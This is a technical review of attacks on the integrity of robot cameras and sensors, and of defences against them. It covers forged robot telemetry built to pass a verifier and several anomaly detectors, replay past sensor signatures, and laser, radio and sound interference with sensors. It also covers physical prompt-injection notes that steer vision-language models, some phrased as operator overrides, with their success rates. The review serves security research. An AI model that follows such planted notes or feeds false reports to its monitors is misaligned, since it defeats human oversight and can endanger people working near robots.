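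Setting up the session takes time whenever the camera starts, which matters for a machine that needs images as soon as it turns on. MIPI Alliance planned an optional mode for 2026 that halves the number of handshake operations.

*Signing Right Away* explains that the MIPI framework lets the receiver inside a closed system verify that its data came from the sensor. But the sensor and receiver share the key used to make the tags, so the receiver could have made them itself. After an accident, investigators who suspect the robot's computer can't use stored tags to prove what the camera sent, though they could use digital signatures.

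### Protection between programs

MIPI's protection ends when the images reach the processor. The driver then turns them into ROS 2 messages for the robot's other programs. SROS 2 can protect those messages using the security standard of DDS, the messaging system underneath ROS 2. Each program receives a certificate and a list of permissions, and can encrypt what it sends. A program with permission only to read the wrist camera's topic can't publish its own pictures there, and neither can an outsider on the network.

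However, the certificate in SROS 2 belongs to software, so a receiver can confirm that the camera driver published a frame but not that the frame came from the camera. Between the MIPI link and SROS 2, the image sits in the computer's memory without a tag from either. An attacker can change it there without breaking any cryptography, and SROS 2 will authenticate the changed image like any other.

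Shen and colleagues used this gap to replace the data from their Franka robot arm. They considered a workplace where one robot hands a task to another. Before the second robot continues, a verifier uses the joint readings and camera images that the first robot reports to check that it has done its part. The verifier may be a person, a monitoring program or another robot, and it has no trusted sensor of its own to watch the arm.

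The attacker gets a malicious software package onto the arm's computer, but doesn't alter the operating system's core or the official ROS 2 files, steal SROS 2 keys or touch the robot. When a program tries to publish a message, the malicious code intercepts it, replaces its contents and passes it to the genuine ROS 2 software.

The false joint readings that replaced the real ones came from a simulated arm on the attacker's computer. The simulated arm carried out the real arm's assigned task while the attacker steered the real arm from a keyboard. Shen and colleagues ran a pick-and-place task 100 times with SROS 2 and 100 times without it, and the attack succeeded in every run.

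A run counted as a success if the arm carried out unauthorised movements while the operator's display continued to show the normal task. The 100% figure therefore measures how reliably the false data replaced the real data, not how often a suspicious observer would have believed it. The paper gives several figures for the variation in message timing, all between 2 and 4 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 33 milliseconds between joint readings. No messages were lost.

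To test whether software could recognise the forgery, the team built four detectors and replayed the attack 100 times against each. All four checked joint data rather than camera images. Simulated arms move too smoothly, so the team had added small tremors like those of a real arm and calculated position, speed and torque from the resulting movement. The table shows how often the forged readings passed each detector, with and without these additions.

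| What the detector checks | Plain simulator data that passed | Complete forgery that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and effort stay within normal limits | 97% | 98% |
| Reported speed matches the change in position | 11% | 100% |
| Tremors in different joints are related as in a real arm | 5% | 95% |
| Changes over time fit a small model trained on real readings | 13% | 87% |

Three of the four detectors work well against a careless forger. They fail once the forger has modelled the property they test, and the speed check fails completely, because the forged speed is calculated from the forged position. Running all four together would help only a little. The detectors caught 2, 0, 5 and 13% of the complete forgeries, so a monitor that raised the alarm whenever any of them did would catch between 13% and 20%. Shen and colleagues don't report how often the detectors raise false alarms,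 which an operator would need to know before using even the combined monitor.

The evidence on camera images is much weaker. After the simulated arm had finished the task, the team gave an image-generating model a real picture of the starting position and simulated pictures of the start and the end. The model produced realistic pictures of the finished task, with the object in its target place, one for an outside camera and one for the wrist camera. The paper shows these pictures but gives no success rate, and no detector or human judge examined them. The pictures are stills of the final state, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could feed a robot false live video while it works.

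Shen and colleagues argue that forging several live camera feeds at once is impractical, as is checking every live feed in a warehouse. They therefore treat a single final picture, like the photo that proves a food delivery, as the realistic case. They seem right about checking at large sites, although a verifier could check a few feeds at random moments. Whether live forgery is impractical depends on how often the robot's model takes a new image. An attacker has time to prepare each picture if a planner takes one every few seconds, but very little if a model controls the arm directly. An attacker may also not need to generate whole pictures, since Peri and Wool added a stop sign to genuine frames and RoboSpoof edited existing video. Live forgery is harder than faking a single photo, but these examples make it unsafe to assume that nobody can do it.

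### Moving the signature to the sensor

Shen and colleagues propose, but didn't build, a trusted component at the sensor that signs every reading together with a counter that only goes up. This would stop the substitution they demonstrated, as long as the verifier checks the sensor's signature and not just the one SROS 2 adds later.

They also say that the counter would prevent replay, which is true if the verifier follows the whole stream. A verifier that checks only one final picture per job can still accept an old one. Suppose the arm completes its first job correctly and the camera signs frames 500 and 501, both of which show a part in its tray. The malicious software delivers frame 500 and keeps frame 501. On the second job, it makes the arm drop the part somewhere else and then delivers frame 501. The signature is valid and the number is higher than 500, so the verifier accepts a picture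 of the first job as proof of the second. To prevent this, the verifier can send a random nonce after the second job and require the camera to include it in the signature.

Sensor signatures don't protect the commands sent to the arm. Malicious software can still make the arm move dangerously, and the verifier will detect this only after the movement has begun. The joint readings also need their own signing hardware, either in each joint or in the arm's controller.

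The idea of a sensor that signs its own readings is older than ROS 2. In 2010, Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman of Microsoft Research described two designs for phones in *I Am a Sensor, and I Approve This Message*. The first uses a security chip already in the phone and isolates the software that reads the sensors from other programs. It needs no extra hardware, but the user has to trust that software. The second builds signing into each sensor, which costs more but means that most of the phone's software no longer has to be trusted. Both designs rely on a root of trust, a component that must work correctly for any later check to be valid, and the second design makes it smaller.

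A camera runs its own software, so the point at which it signs the image also matters. *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on cameras that use AI to turn raw sensor data into a finished picture. An attacker who compromises that AI can hide a person from the picture. If the camera signs after this step, it signs a picture that is already missing the person.

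Signing the raw data avoids this, but the receiver still has to process that data. Husain and Nguyen describe how Apple handles this for its reference images. Each sensor creates its own key pair in the factory, and Apple certifies the public key. Apple's servers then check the sensor's signature on the raw data, produce the finished picture with publicly inspectable settings, and sign the result. Contacting a server for every frame would be too slow for many robots. A robot could instead check and process the raw frames on its own computer, but it would then have to handle large uncompressed images and protect its processing software.

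Attestation can help with that software. A common form works as the computer starts. Before each program runs, the stage before it computes the program's hash and adds it to a protected register *r* in a security chip:

*r*(new) = H(*r*(old), H(program))

No program can return the register to an earlier value without restarting the computer, so the register's final value depends on everything that ran and the order in which it ran. The chip signs this value together with a nonce from the verifier, who compares the signed value with the value for an approved system.

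How much this helps depends on what the list of hashes covers. The attack by Shen and colleagues left every official ROS 2 file unchanged, so an attestation of only those files would pass. The attestation would also have to cover any other code that the camera driver loads while it runs. That is difficult when the packages come from many suppliers, because the verifier needs an approved hash for each package and has to update the list whenever one changes.

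ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that researchers at Cybernews found a set of tools that feeds recorded or live video into identity-checking apps as if it came from the phone's camera. The tools work on phones whose owners have removed the normal software restrictions, and they can imitate some of the hardware signatures that apps look for. The researchers found no evidence of widespread use, and they recommend requiring the hardware itself to respond to nonces. A robot's owner or maintenance worker can have the same control over its computer as these owners have over their phones.

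### A genuine camera that signed the wrong picture

Public tests of cameras that sign their images began earlier in news photography than in robotics, and some of the news cameras follow the C2PA standard. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) gives a C2PA example of the "analog hole" described earlier, in which someone photographed a deepfake with a camera app and the picture passed verification.

Nikon ran into a different problem in September 2025 with its Z6III, a camera that could sign pictures under C2PA. The camera's multiple-exposure mode combines a new exposure with a stored picture, and a photographer found that the stored picture could come from outside the signing system. The camera then signed the combination as if it had captured the whole image itself. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

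The camera's own software passed a stored file to the part that signs new pictures, so capture integrity failed inside a genuine product without anyone stealing a key or breaking the cryptography. Robot cameras can have similar features. For example, many industrial cameras can send a built-in test picture in place of the live view, and a camera that signs its output without recording its mode would sign that picture too. A maker can include the mode in the signed data, so that the robot can reject anything except live capture, or can prevent the camera from signing in other modes.

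Nikon's revocation also took certificates away from photographers who had never misused the feature, because when a flaw affects every camera of one model, the maker can't easily use certificates to separate honest pictures from false ones. A newspaper can still rely on the photographer's word and on other pictures of the event. But a warehouse with two hundred robots that all use the same camera would have to take them out of service or let them run on images they can no longer verify. Robots without a network connection will keep accepting the revoked certificates until someone updates them.

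### Verified senders with false data

Signatures give even less protection when the owner of a valid key wants to deceive. This problem arises when robots or vehicles share what they see. In collaborative perception, nearby cars exchange sensor data so each can detect things hidden from its own sensors, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. The receiving car can check that a message came from a registered vehicle, but an attacker who controls that vehicle can put false data in the message before signing it.

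Marco Calipari and three colleagues examined false camera feeds in this setting in *CIAK-CP*, a 2026 conference paper listed on his TUM page, *M.Sc. Marco Calipari*. Feed injection is a serious threat here because the owner of the sending car may be innocent. If someone replaces the images before the car's software processes them, the software correctly computes results from false images and signs those results with the car's genuine key. The receiving car then gets a validly signed message that describes a false road scene.

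The shared data is often hard to inspect because many systems exchange features rather than pictures. Features are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image on the way to recognising objects. According to *GLST* (2026), an attacker can adjust these numbers so that they look normal but still mislead the receiving car's detector. Sharing only the most important regions to save bandwidth may make this worse, because an attacker can concentrate the changes in the regions that the receiver is most likely to use. Many earlier attacks were easy to detect or had been tried only in scenes that researchers set up by hand, so Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, designed false data to avoid detection and cause unsafe driving.

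Other vehicles can help expose a false message. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), cars compared their views to find contradictions. In simulation, this detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%. The study used laser scanners, which measure distances directly, so the figures may not carry over to cameras. Even a 3% false positive rate is a burden if attacks are rare. For example, if 10 of 10,000 shared observations were false, the method would catch about 9 of them but also reject about 300 honest ones.

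Authentication is still useful when comparing reports from several cars, because it limits how many fake cars one attacker can invent. Without keys, a single computer could pretend to be ten cars that all report an empty road. If each car has its own certificate, the attacker has to take over ten cars or obtain ten certificates to produce the same ten reports.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) considers a case in which majority voting among vehicles fails. An attacker may control up to *n* − 1 of the *n* vehicles, and the car that receives the messages may be one of them without detecting it, so it can't rely on its own camera to settle a disagreement. If two of three vehicles send the same false picture of the road, a majority vote would accept it and discard the data from the only uncompromised vehicle.

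## Genuine cameras made to record a false scene

An attacker can mislead a robot through a genuine camera by staging a false scene in front of the lens, disturbing the sensor with an outside signal, or placing a real object in view that the robot's model misreads. In nearly all of these attacks, the camera puts a valid signature on a misleading image. The exception is interference with the link between the sensor and the processor, where the signature's validity depends on where the camera signs the image.

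### False light in front of the lens

Recapture needs only a print or a screen, and recognition software often identifies the objects shown there as it would in a real scene. Many laboratory tests of cameras depend on this. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) pointed three cameras at a monitor displaying 100 road pictures and sent the recordings to four object detectors. They were studying radio interference, but their experiment relied on the detectors recognising cars and people on a monitor.

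A print or screen works best against a camera that doesn't move. Suppose a robot's wrist camera is 40 centimetres from a cup and 120 centimetres from the wall behind it. If the arm moves the camera 20 centimetres forward, the cup doubles in size in the image while the wall grows by only a fifth. If the camera is instead facing a flat print of the scene 40 centimetres away, the same movement doubles both. To fool a moving camera, the attacker needs a screen whose picture changes with the arm's movement, and has to know where the camera is at every moment. Screens and prints can also leave traces in the image, such as fine patterns from the screen's pixels, which some forgery detectors look for.

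A projector adds a false figure to a real floor or wall, or shines it straight into the lens. Ben Nassi and colleagues drew attention to this method in 2020 by projecting images of people and road signs that driver-assistance systems in cars treated as real. The attacker needs a line of sight to the surface or the lens, but doesn't have to hold anything in front of the camera. *Phantom Menace* describes the recorded light as a sum,

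*I* = *L* + *A*

where *L* is the ordinary light from the scene and *A* is the light the attacker adds. The sum also explains the main limit of projection. A projector can't remove light, so it can't make any point darker than the ordinary lighting leaves it, and in strong sunlight the added figure may be too faint to recognise. A figure on a wall is also flat, and a robot with a depth camera can measure that.

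### Signals that disturb the sensor

A bright laser aimed at the lens can saturate the sensor, turning part or all of the image white. A quickly flickering laser gives the attacker more control over a camera with a rolling shutter, which reads its rows one after another. The laser is on while the camera exposes some rows and off during others, which draws coloured stripes across the picture. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) points out that attacks with light require a line of sight to the camera and can change only whole rows, and that a simple alarm can detect a frame that is suddenly far too bright.

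Köhler and colleagues used radio waves to get finer control over one type of sensor. A CCD sensor moves the charge from all its pixels, one after another, through a single measuring circuit. A nearby transmitter can induce a voltage along this path, and the circuit can't distinguish it from charge that came from light. The brightness of a pixel becomes

*Y* = *α*(*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the charge from light, *D* is the charge from the interference and *α* is the camera's amplification. The pixels pass through the circuit in a fixed order, so the timing of the signal determines which of them change.

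The team tested two CCD cameras in a dark, shielded box. Transmitting about 100 milliwatts from an antenna 3 centimetres away, they added a logo to one camera's black image, and Google's image-recognition service read the words in it. The effect disappeared when they switched the camera off, which ruled out interference with the cables. The transmitter could only brighten pixels, and the logo was out of position because the attacker can't tell when the camera starts a new frame. Beyond 50 centimetres the signal was too weak to distort the image substantially. By the standard radio formula the team uses to estimate range, reaching ten times as far with the same antennas takes a hundred times the power.

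Four years later, Ren, Jiang and colleagues removed several of these limits in *GhostShot*. They controlled the strength and phase of the signal, which let them darken pixels as well as brighten them, choose colours, and work in normal lighting. They could also hold a false picture in the same place from frame to frame. All 15 commercial CCD cameras they tested were vulnerable in their original metal cases. The effect was weaker on the six digital cameras, where the interference raised brightness by 41 to 103 levels out of 255. It added 156 levels on the most vulnerable of the nine analogue surveillance cameras.

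Ren and colleagues then tried the attack on recognition software, with the antenna 7 centimetres from a camera that faced a monitor. They added flames to pictures without fire and hid the flames in pictures with fire, using 100 pictures of each kind from each of two collections. Two fire detectors classified 77 to 83% of the pictures correctly before the attack and 15 to 21% during it, so the attack reversed most of their answers. In another test, they added people to 60 night scenes, and three object detectors found all of them.

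Few robots are likely to be exposed to this attack. Köhler and colleagues note that CMOS sensors have almost entirely replaced older CCD sensors in consumer devices and self-driving vehicles, though CCD sensors are still used in industrial automation, microscopes and some surveillance. A CMOS sensor measures the charge inside each pixel, so there is no long shared path for interference to enter. Köhler and colleagues found no effect in two CMOS cameras, and Ren and colleagues also found nothing similar in CMOS cameras. Distance also limits the attack. Ren and colleagues measured the effect up to 60 centimetres away and found that it weakened steadily with distance, so the attacker has to leave a device beside the camera or bring much stronger equipment.

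A CCD sensor can also help detect such interference, because some of its pixels are usually covered to keep out light and give the camera a reference for black. If these pixels suddenly register brightness, the signal can't have come from the scene. Ren and colleagues propose checking them, improving the shielding, and adding a filter in front of the converter that turns the signal into numbers. If the camera signed the readings from its covered pixels together with the image, the robot would have evidence about how the image was made, which a signature over the visible pixels alone doesn't provide.

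#### Interference after the sensor

CMOS cameras have a different weak point, the link that carries image data from the sensor to the image processor. Jiang and colleagues disturbed this link with radio signals in eight camera systems, including two dashboard cameras, a home security camera and a phone. They traced the effect on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer often used in robotics, and found that the receiving chip discards any row that arrives with errors and the next good row takes its place.

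Losing one row changes the colours in the image because the sensor alternates rows of blue and green filters with rows of green and red ones. Every later row moves up one place, and the processor reads its values as the wrong colours. The picture turns purple below that point until another row disappears and restores the order. The attacker can choose where the purple band begins and ends by timing two short bursts of interference. If many rows disappear, the lower part of the image contains the start of the next frame.

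One purple band caused errors in four object detectors in 83 to 99% of attempts. On average, they missed an object in 77% of attempts, detected one that wasn't there in 60% and mislabelled one in 28%. The attacker couldn't choose which object the band would affect, and Jiang and colleagues made only preliminary tests of targeted attacks. The attack worked from 15 to 82 millimetres away, depending on the camera, and from a little over 30 centimetres with a directional antenna. The team also built a battery-powered device for under $40. It was less than 15 centimetres long, and someone could leave it beside a camera during maintenance.

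If the sensor signs its data before sending them over the link, as in the MIPI scheme, the damaged rows fail the check, and the robot loses the image instead of accepting a false one. A camera that signs after image processing would put a valid signature on the image with the purple band. The link's ordinary checksum could also help, because the interference damages rows at random and can't produce a matching checksum. On the Raspberry Pi, the receiving chip had already recorded the errors, but the image processor used the incomplete frame anyway.

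#### Sound and camera stabilisers

Many cameras use a small motion sensor to correct for shaking. Sound at the right pitch makes parts of this sensor vibrate, so it reports movement that isn't happening. A camera that stabilises its image in software or by shifting the lens then corrects for the false movement and blurs the picture.

Drones often carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it steady. In a 2026 poster, *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, Li, Brewington and colleagues used sound to make the gimbal turn the camera. Software that follows a person from frame to frame assumes that the view changes smoothly, so when the view jumps, it may lose the person or start to follow somebody else.

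In simulations with five tracking programs, the attack made the drone switch to the attacker's chosen person in 80.6% of trials and lose its target in another 15.5%. These add up to 96.1%, the figure in the poster's text, but its abstract gives 98.3%. Li and colleagues also report 95.5% success on a real commercial drone, tested on a bench and in flight, but they don't give the number of trials or the distance.

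The attacker needs a gimbal identical to the drone's to measure how it responds to sound, and must know where the drone, the target and the decoy are during the attack. The sound can come from a loudspeaker or from a small vibrating disc attached to the gimbal, but attaching the disc requires access to the drone beforehand.

Every frame from the gimbal camera is an accurate picture of a real scene. In terms of the earlier model, the error is in *p*, the camera's position and direction. The drone can't use its motion sensor to confirm the camera's direction, because the sound has corrupted that sensor too. A signature from the motion sensor would authenticate false readings, just as a signature from a disturbed CCD sensor does.

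### A robot arm under interference

Most of these experiments measured how well software recognises objects in single images. *Phantom Menace* examined what happens when the images control a robot arm. The researchers used a method they call "Real-Sim-Real", which moves from real interference to simulation and back:

1. They shone a laser directly at a real camera, projected false images onto a white background, and recorded the resulting patterns. For most of the other attacks, they relied on the effects that earlier studies had documented.
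2. They added these effects to the images in a robot simulator at weak, medium and strong settings. The strong setting for laser blinding, for example, mixes 90% laser pattern with 10% original image.
3. They ran four vision-language-action models (VLAs) through four collections of simulated tasks. The collections vary the position of objects, the objects themselves, the goal and the length of the task.
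4. They used the settings found in simulation for attacks on a real Franka arm that had to pick up a block and put it down. One camera watched the table and another sat on the gripper.

The attacker in this study knows nothing about the model's inner workings. The researchers further trained four models, OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast, on simulated tasks and on an hour of recorded movements for the real arm. The table gives the average share of simulated tasks completed at the strong setting, then the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm.

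| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%; 5 of 10 | 97%; 8 of 10 | 94%; 10 of 10 | 86%; 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0 of 10 | 48%; 0 of 10 | 53%; 0 of 10 | 61%; 0 of 10 |
| Projected light | 39%; 0 of 10 | 93%; 1 of 10 | 91%; 1 of 10 | 84%; 0 of 10 |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 6%; 0 of 10 | 83%; 0 of 10 | 76%; 3 of 10 | 78%; 0 of 10 |
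| Coloured stripes from radio interference | 46%; 0 of 10 | 96%; 0 of 10 | 93%; 6 of 10 | 84%; 0 of 10 |
| Displaced rows from radio interference | 2%; 0 of 10 | 66%; 0 of 10 | 76%; 0 of 10 | 76%; 0 of 10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0%; 0 of 10 | 45%; 0 of 10 | 61%; 1 of 10 | 68%; 0 of 10 |

In the simulator, laser blinding, displaced rows and blur reduced performance the most because they removed information about where objects were. Projected light and coloured stripes left most objects recognisable. Success rates fell more on long tasks than on short ones. Strong blur cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 95% to 10% on the long tasks, but only from 98% to 91% on the tasks that vary object positions. This is consistent with errors accumulating as each action changes the next image.

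OpenVLA was by far the most fragile model. *Phantom Menace* attributes the other three models' better results partly to their use of several cameras and, for OpenVLA-OFT, also to readings of the arm's position. It suggests that π0 and π0-fast may also have done better because they memorised which movements go with which scene. A microphone test supports the idea that memorised scenes can help a model. When the researchers drowned out the spoken instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of tasks in the collection that varies the objects, where each scene goes with only one instruction. A model that has memorised its scenes may need less from the camera, so the simulator may overstate how well these models would cope with interference in a new workplace.

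The results on the real arm are much worse. The four models completed 33 of 40 trials without interference, but only 12 of 240 with interference to the cameras. In failed trials, the arm dropped objects, hit objects or its surroundings, picked up the wrong object, or moved erratically. Each combination had only ten trials, and a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten about 6% of the time. But the overall drop is too large to be due to chance.

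Interference harmed the models in both the simulated and real tests in *Phantom Menace*, but the amount of harm differed, although the paper claims that the two sets of results agree strongly. With projected light and radio-induced stripes, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast averaged success rates between 84 and 96% in the simulator, but completed only 8 of 60 trials on the real arm. The real-arm tests involved a different task and much less training data, and real interference may vary from frame to frame in ways the simulator doesn't model. Whatever the cause, a robot maker can't use good results in this simulator as evidence that a robot will withstand the same kind of attack.

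These attacks also differ from a convincing false scene in that they made the robot fail without giving the attacker control over what it did next. That may be enough to stop a production line, but an attacker who wants the arm to make a particular movement needs another method.

#### Training on disturbed images

The researchers also tried a defence called adversarial training, in which the model learns from disturbed images as well as clean ones. They applied one of the six kinds of camera interference, chosen at random and at a random strength, to 30% of the training data. They then tested the models in the simulator at the medium setting. The largest gains were for OpenVLA, whose average results over the four task collections were:

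| Medium interference | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 74% |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 70% |
| Projected light | 42% | 45% |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 24% | 68% |
| Coloured stripes from radio interference | 43% | 62% |
| Displaced rows from radio interference | 4% | 16% |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0% | 44% |

The stronger models gained less because they had less to recover. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 68% to over 96% under blur, and from 75% to 93% with displaced rows. All four models performed only slightly worse on clean images.

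The training and the tests used the same six kinds of interference, so the results don't show how a trained model would handle other kinds. *Phantom Menace* gives no results for trained models on the real arm, where the attacks did far more damage than in the simulator. The training is also meant to help the robot continue its task with a damaged image, but a robot near people may need to detect the damage and stop.

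### Real objects and written commands

To compute an adversarial patch, an attacker usually starts with a random pattern, measures how it changes the output of the target model or a similar one, and adjusts it repeatedly until it has the desired effect. The printed patch has to keep working when the distance, angle and lighting change. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to printed patches in 2017 and altered stop signs in 2018. Patches still work against newer models, as in the earlier test with the robot arm and the yellow duck.

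Physical prompt injection can be simpler because the attacker doesn't have to compute anything and may need only a note on a sheet of paper. CHAI, the 2025 study that used the small robotic car at UC Santa Cruz, combined the two approaches by generating the misleading text through optimisation. According to Samarakoon and colleagues, the attack misled models in navigation, driving and drone tasks.

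As with the lift notice described earlier, a picture of such a note can satisfy every claim about an image except sufficiency. The note really is on the wall, but that doesn't show that its writer is allowed to give the robot orders. Depth sensors and extra cameras help against a staged scene, but here they would only confirm that the sheet of paper is there. The solution therefore has to be in how the robot uses the text it reads.

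#### Notes for a moving vehicle

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed notes where a small ground vehicle's camera would record them. The vehicle sent camera images to a server, where a model chose actions such as stopping or turning. The attacker knew the model's assigned name, "Nova", but not the task the user had given the vehicle.

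In a first test, all four models ignored a command addressed to "Bob" but followed the same command addressed to "Nova". The team then generated many possible notes and selected the one that another model could read most reliably. They placed it in the part of the scene that an image-analysis model weighted most heavily.

In the physical tests, six models followed the note in 80 to 98% of cases. Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the response contained the word the attacker wanted, such as "stop". This is reasonable when the response is a driving command, but it could also count a response that mentions the word without acting on it. They don't report the number of trials.

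The attack depends on whether the model can read the note. Success ranged from 81 to 99% across the models at 1 metre, but from 5 to 36% at 5 metres. The note appears larger as a vehicle approaches, so distance may only delay the attack. At night, success was still between 55 and 97%. Changing the viewing angle by up to 20 degrees had little effect, but at 60 degrees success fell to between 3 and 31%, although the paper calls the attack highly robust to such changes. GPT-4 Turbo followed 98% of English notes but only 19% of Chinese ones, while GPT-4o followed 87% or more in all four languages tested.

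#### Notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon and colleagues tested which kinds of note mislead models. They photographed a robot's workspace from above, with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan the next movement. The correct answer was always to put a fruit in the blue basket. They tried 20 misleading notes and a harmless one that read "Have a nice day!", with three table arrangements and three wordings of the operator's command.

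The study ran each combination ten times, for 5,670 trials in total. The repeats used identical images and settings meant to keep a model's answers the same, so the study contains only 567 different cases, and the total makes the results look more precise than they are. No robot arm carried out the plans.

Attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused a wrong plan. Attack notes that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Common drop zone", never worked. Notes written to sound authoritative, such as a system update or a safety rule, succeeded in 57 to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's wording, but in only 6 to 13% with Qwen.

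A more detailed command from the operator sometimes made the attack more likely to succeed. Notes that changed the sorting rule had no effect when the operator only asked the robot to put a fruit or a banana in the blue basket. When the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, these notes succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

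The models also wrote short explanations of their plans. The explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, so a supervising program that read the explanations could have caught nearly all of these attacks before the arm moved. The program would need to check whether each plan followed the note, because some explanations mentioned it only to dismiss it.

Samarakoon and colleagues argue that Qwen did well because it paid less attention to text, not because it was better at rejecting instructions. Their figures suggest that it was also better at rejecting them. Qwen often didn't mention the note. It followed the note in about 90 of 1,800 attack trials and explicitly rejected it in about 345, so it complied in roughly a fifth of the cases where its explanation mentioned the note. The same calculation gives about three-quarters for GPT-4o and three-fifths for Gemini.

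Samarakoon and colleagues found success rates far below the 80 to 98% that Ling and colleagues report, and the choice of notes probably explains much of the gap. Ling and colleagues searched for the best wording and position and addressed the model by name. Samarakoon and colleagues averaged their results across 20 notes, including five labels that never worked. Their most effective note, which claimed to be an operator's override, succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models. The most effective notes are a better guide than the average to what a determined attacker could do. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may give different results.

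#### Simple defences against notes

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on the same images. The first added a sentence telling the model to ignore text in the scene. The second asked the same model, in a separate query, whether the plan followed the operator's command. The third used text-recognition software to find and cover any writing before the image went to the model. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

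| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction to ignore text was least reliable with GPT-4o, where two of the notes still succeeded every time when the operator had stated the full sorting rule. The second query sends the same photograph to the same model, so the note can mislead the check as well as the plan. Covering the text avoids both problems if the software finds all of it. The notes in this study were clearly printed and always in the same place, which makes them easier to find than handwriting on a crumpled bag.

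None of the defences reduced the models' success at sorting, but sorting didn't require reading. A warehouse robot may need to read shelf numbers, and a hospital robot may need to read medicine labels. Ling and colleagues tried a compromise that covers only text containing suspicious words. It left more useful text visible but stopped fewer attacks, because a harmful note can use only ordinary words. A robot that has to read its surroundings needs limits on which actions text in the scene can trigger, however the text is worded.

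## Looking for signs of forgery in the image itself

A robot can test a frame for forgery even without a signing key in its camera or a second sensor for comparison. Sensors, screens and video generators leave traces in an image that software can search for. Researchers have tested this software mainly on phone photographs, clips of people speaking and web video, so the error rates they found may not apply to a robot's cameras.

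### Sensor-noise fingerprints

The pixels of a sensor are not perfectly alike. Under the same light, one pixel always reads slightly too high and its neighbour slightly too low. This pattern is called photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. The value that one pixel records is roughly

*y* = (1 + *K*) × *L* + noise

where *L* is the light that reaches the pixel and *K* is the pixel's own small error. The scene changes *L* but not *K*, so the pattern of *K* values over the whole sensor can identify the camera whatever it photographs.

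Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, use the standard way of measuring the pattern:

1. Take a set of images from the camera, 20 in their study, and run each image *I* through a noise filter to get a smooth version *D*.
2. Subtract the smooth version, which leaves the residue *R* = *I* − *D*. This contains the sensor pattern, random noise and some leftover detail from the scene.
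3. Combine the residues, pixel by pixel, into an estimate of the pattern: *K* ≈ Σ(*R* × *D*) / Σ(*D*²). Random noise and scene detail differ between images and largely cancel out, while the sensor pattern adds up.

To test a new image, the software extracts its residue and measures how well it matches the camera's stored pattern. It then shifts the pattern horizontally and vertically and measures the match at every other position. The score is the squared match in the correct position divided by the average squared match elsewhere. A high score means the image probably came from that camera.

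A frame from another camera or a video generator should score low, so the test can expose some injected frames. It doesn't work against a screen placed in front of the lens, because the screen's light reaches the same pixels and the camera adds its usual pattern to the false scene. An attacker who has collected images from the camera, for example by intercepting an unencrypted feed, can also estimate *K* and multiply it into a forged frame.

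The method dates from 2005, and its developers tested it on a million images in 2009 (Butora and Bas, 2024, *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*). It produces many false matches on newer cameras because phones now process their pictures heavily, which leaves a pattern that all phones of one model share.

Loison and colleagues measured the damage on 30 recent phones from Apple, Google and Samsung. They compared each test photo only with phones of the same model and software version, the hardest case. They set the threshold so that 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone passed, a rate they consider too high for forensic work. With the standard score, 11 to 53% of true matches passed, depending on the model and software. With a corrected score, which subtracts the photo's average score against the other phones in its group, 44 to 94% passed.

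The corrected score assumes the true camera is among the candidates. A robot can't assume this, because an injected frame may come from a camera it has never seen or from no camera at all. Each group contained at most six phones, and Loison and colleagues say the method is not yet suitable for operational use.

The test might work better on a robot's cameras than on phones, because a robot maker can arrange to receive raw images. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) found that raw images avoid the false matches that Samsung's processing causes. The robot would have to run the test before it crops or shrinks the frame, because the pixels must line up with the stored pattern.

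### Traces of a screen or print

Recapture leaves different traces, including moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's grid. Another is flicker banding. *RIFLE* (2025) explains that many screens control their brightness by switching their light on and off rapidly, which a camera that reads its sensor row by row records as light and dark stripes. A recaptured image has also passed through two lenses, which softens its edges, and both the camera and the screen have adjusted its contrast and colours.

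All these traces vary with the equipment. *UniDemoiré* (2025) reports that moiré can appear or disappear when the lens's focal length changes. Moiré also depends on the screen's pixel layout and its distance from the camera, so an image without moiré may still show a screen. *VDFP* (2026) notes that flicker bands become stronger with short exposures. A robot could therefore occasionally take a short-exposure frame to make them easier to find, though this wouldn't help detect a printed photograph, which doesn't flicker.

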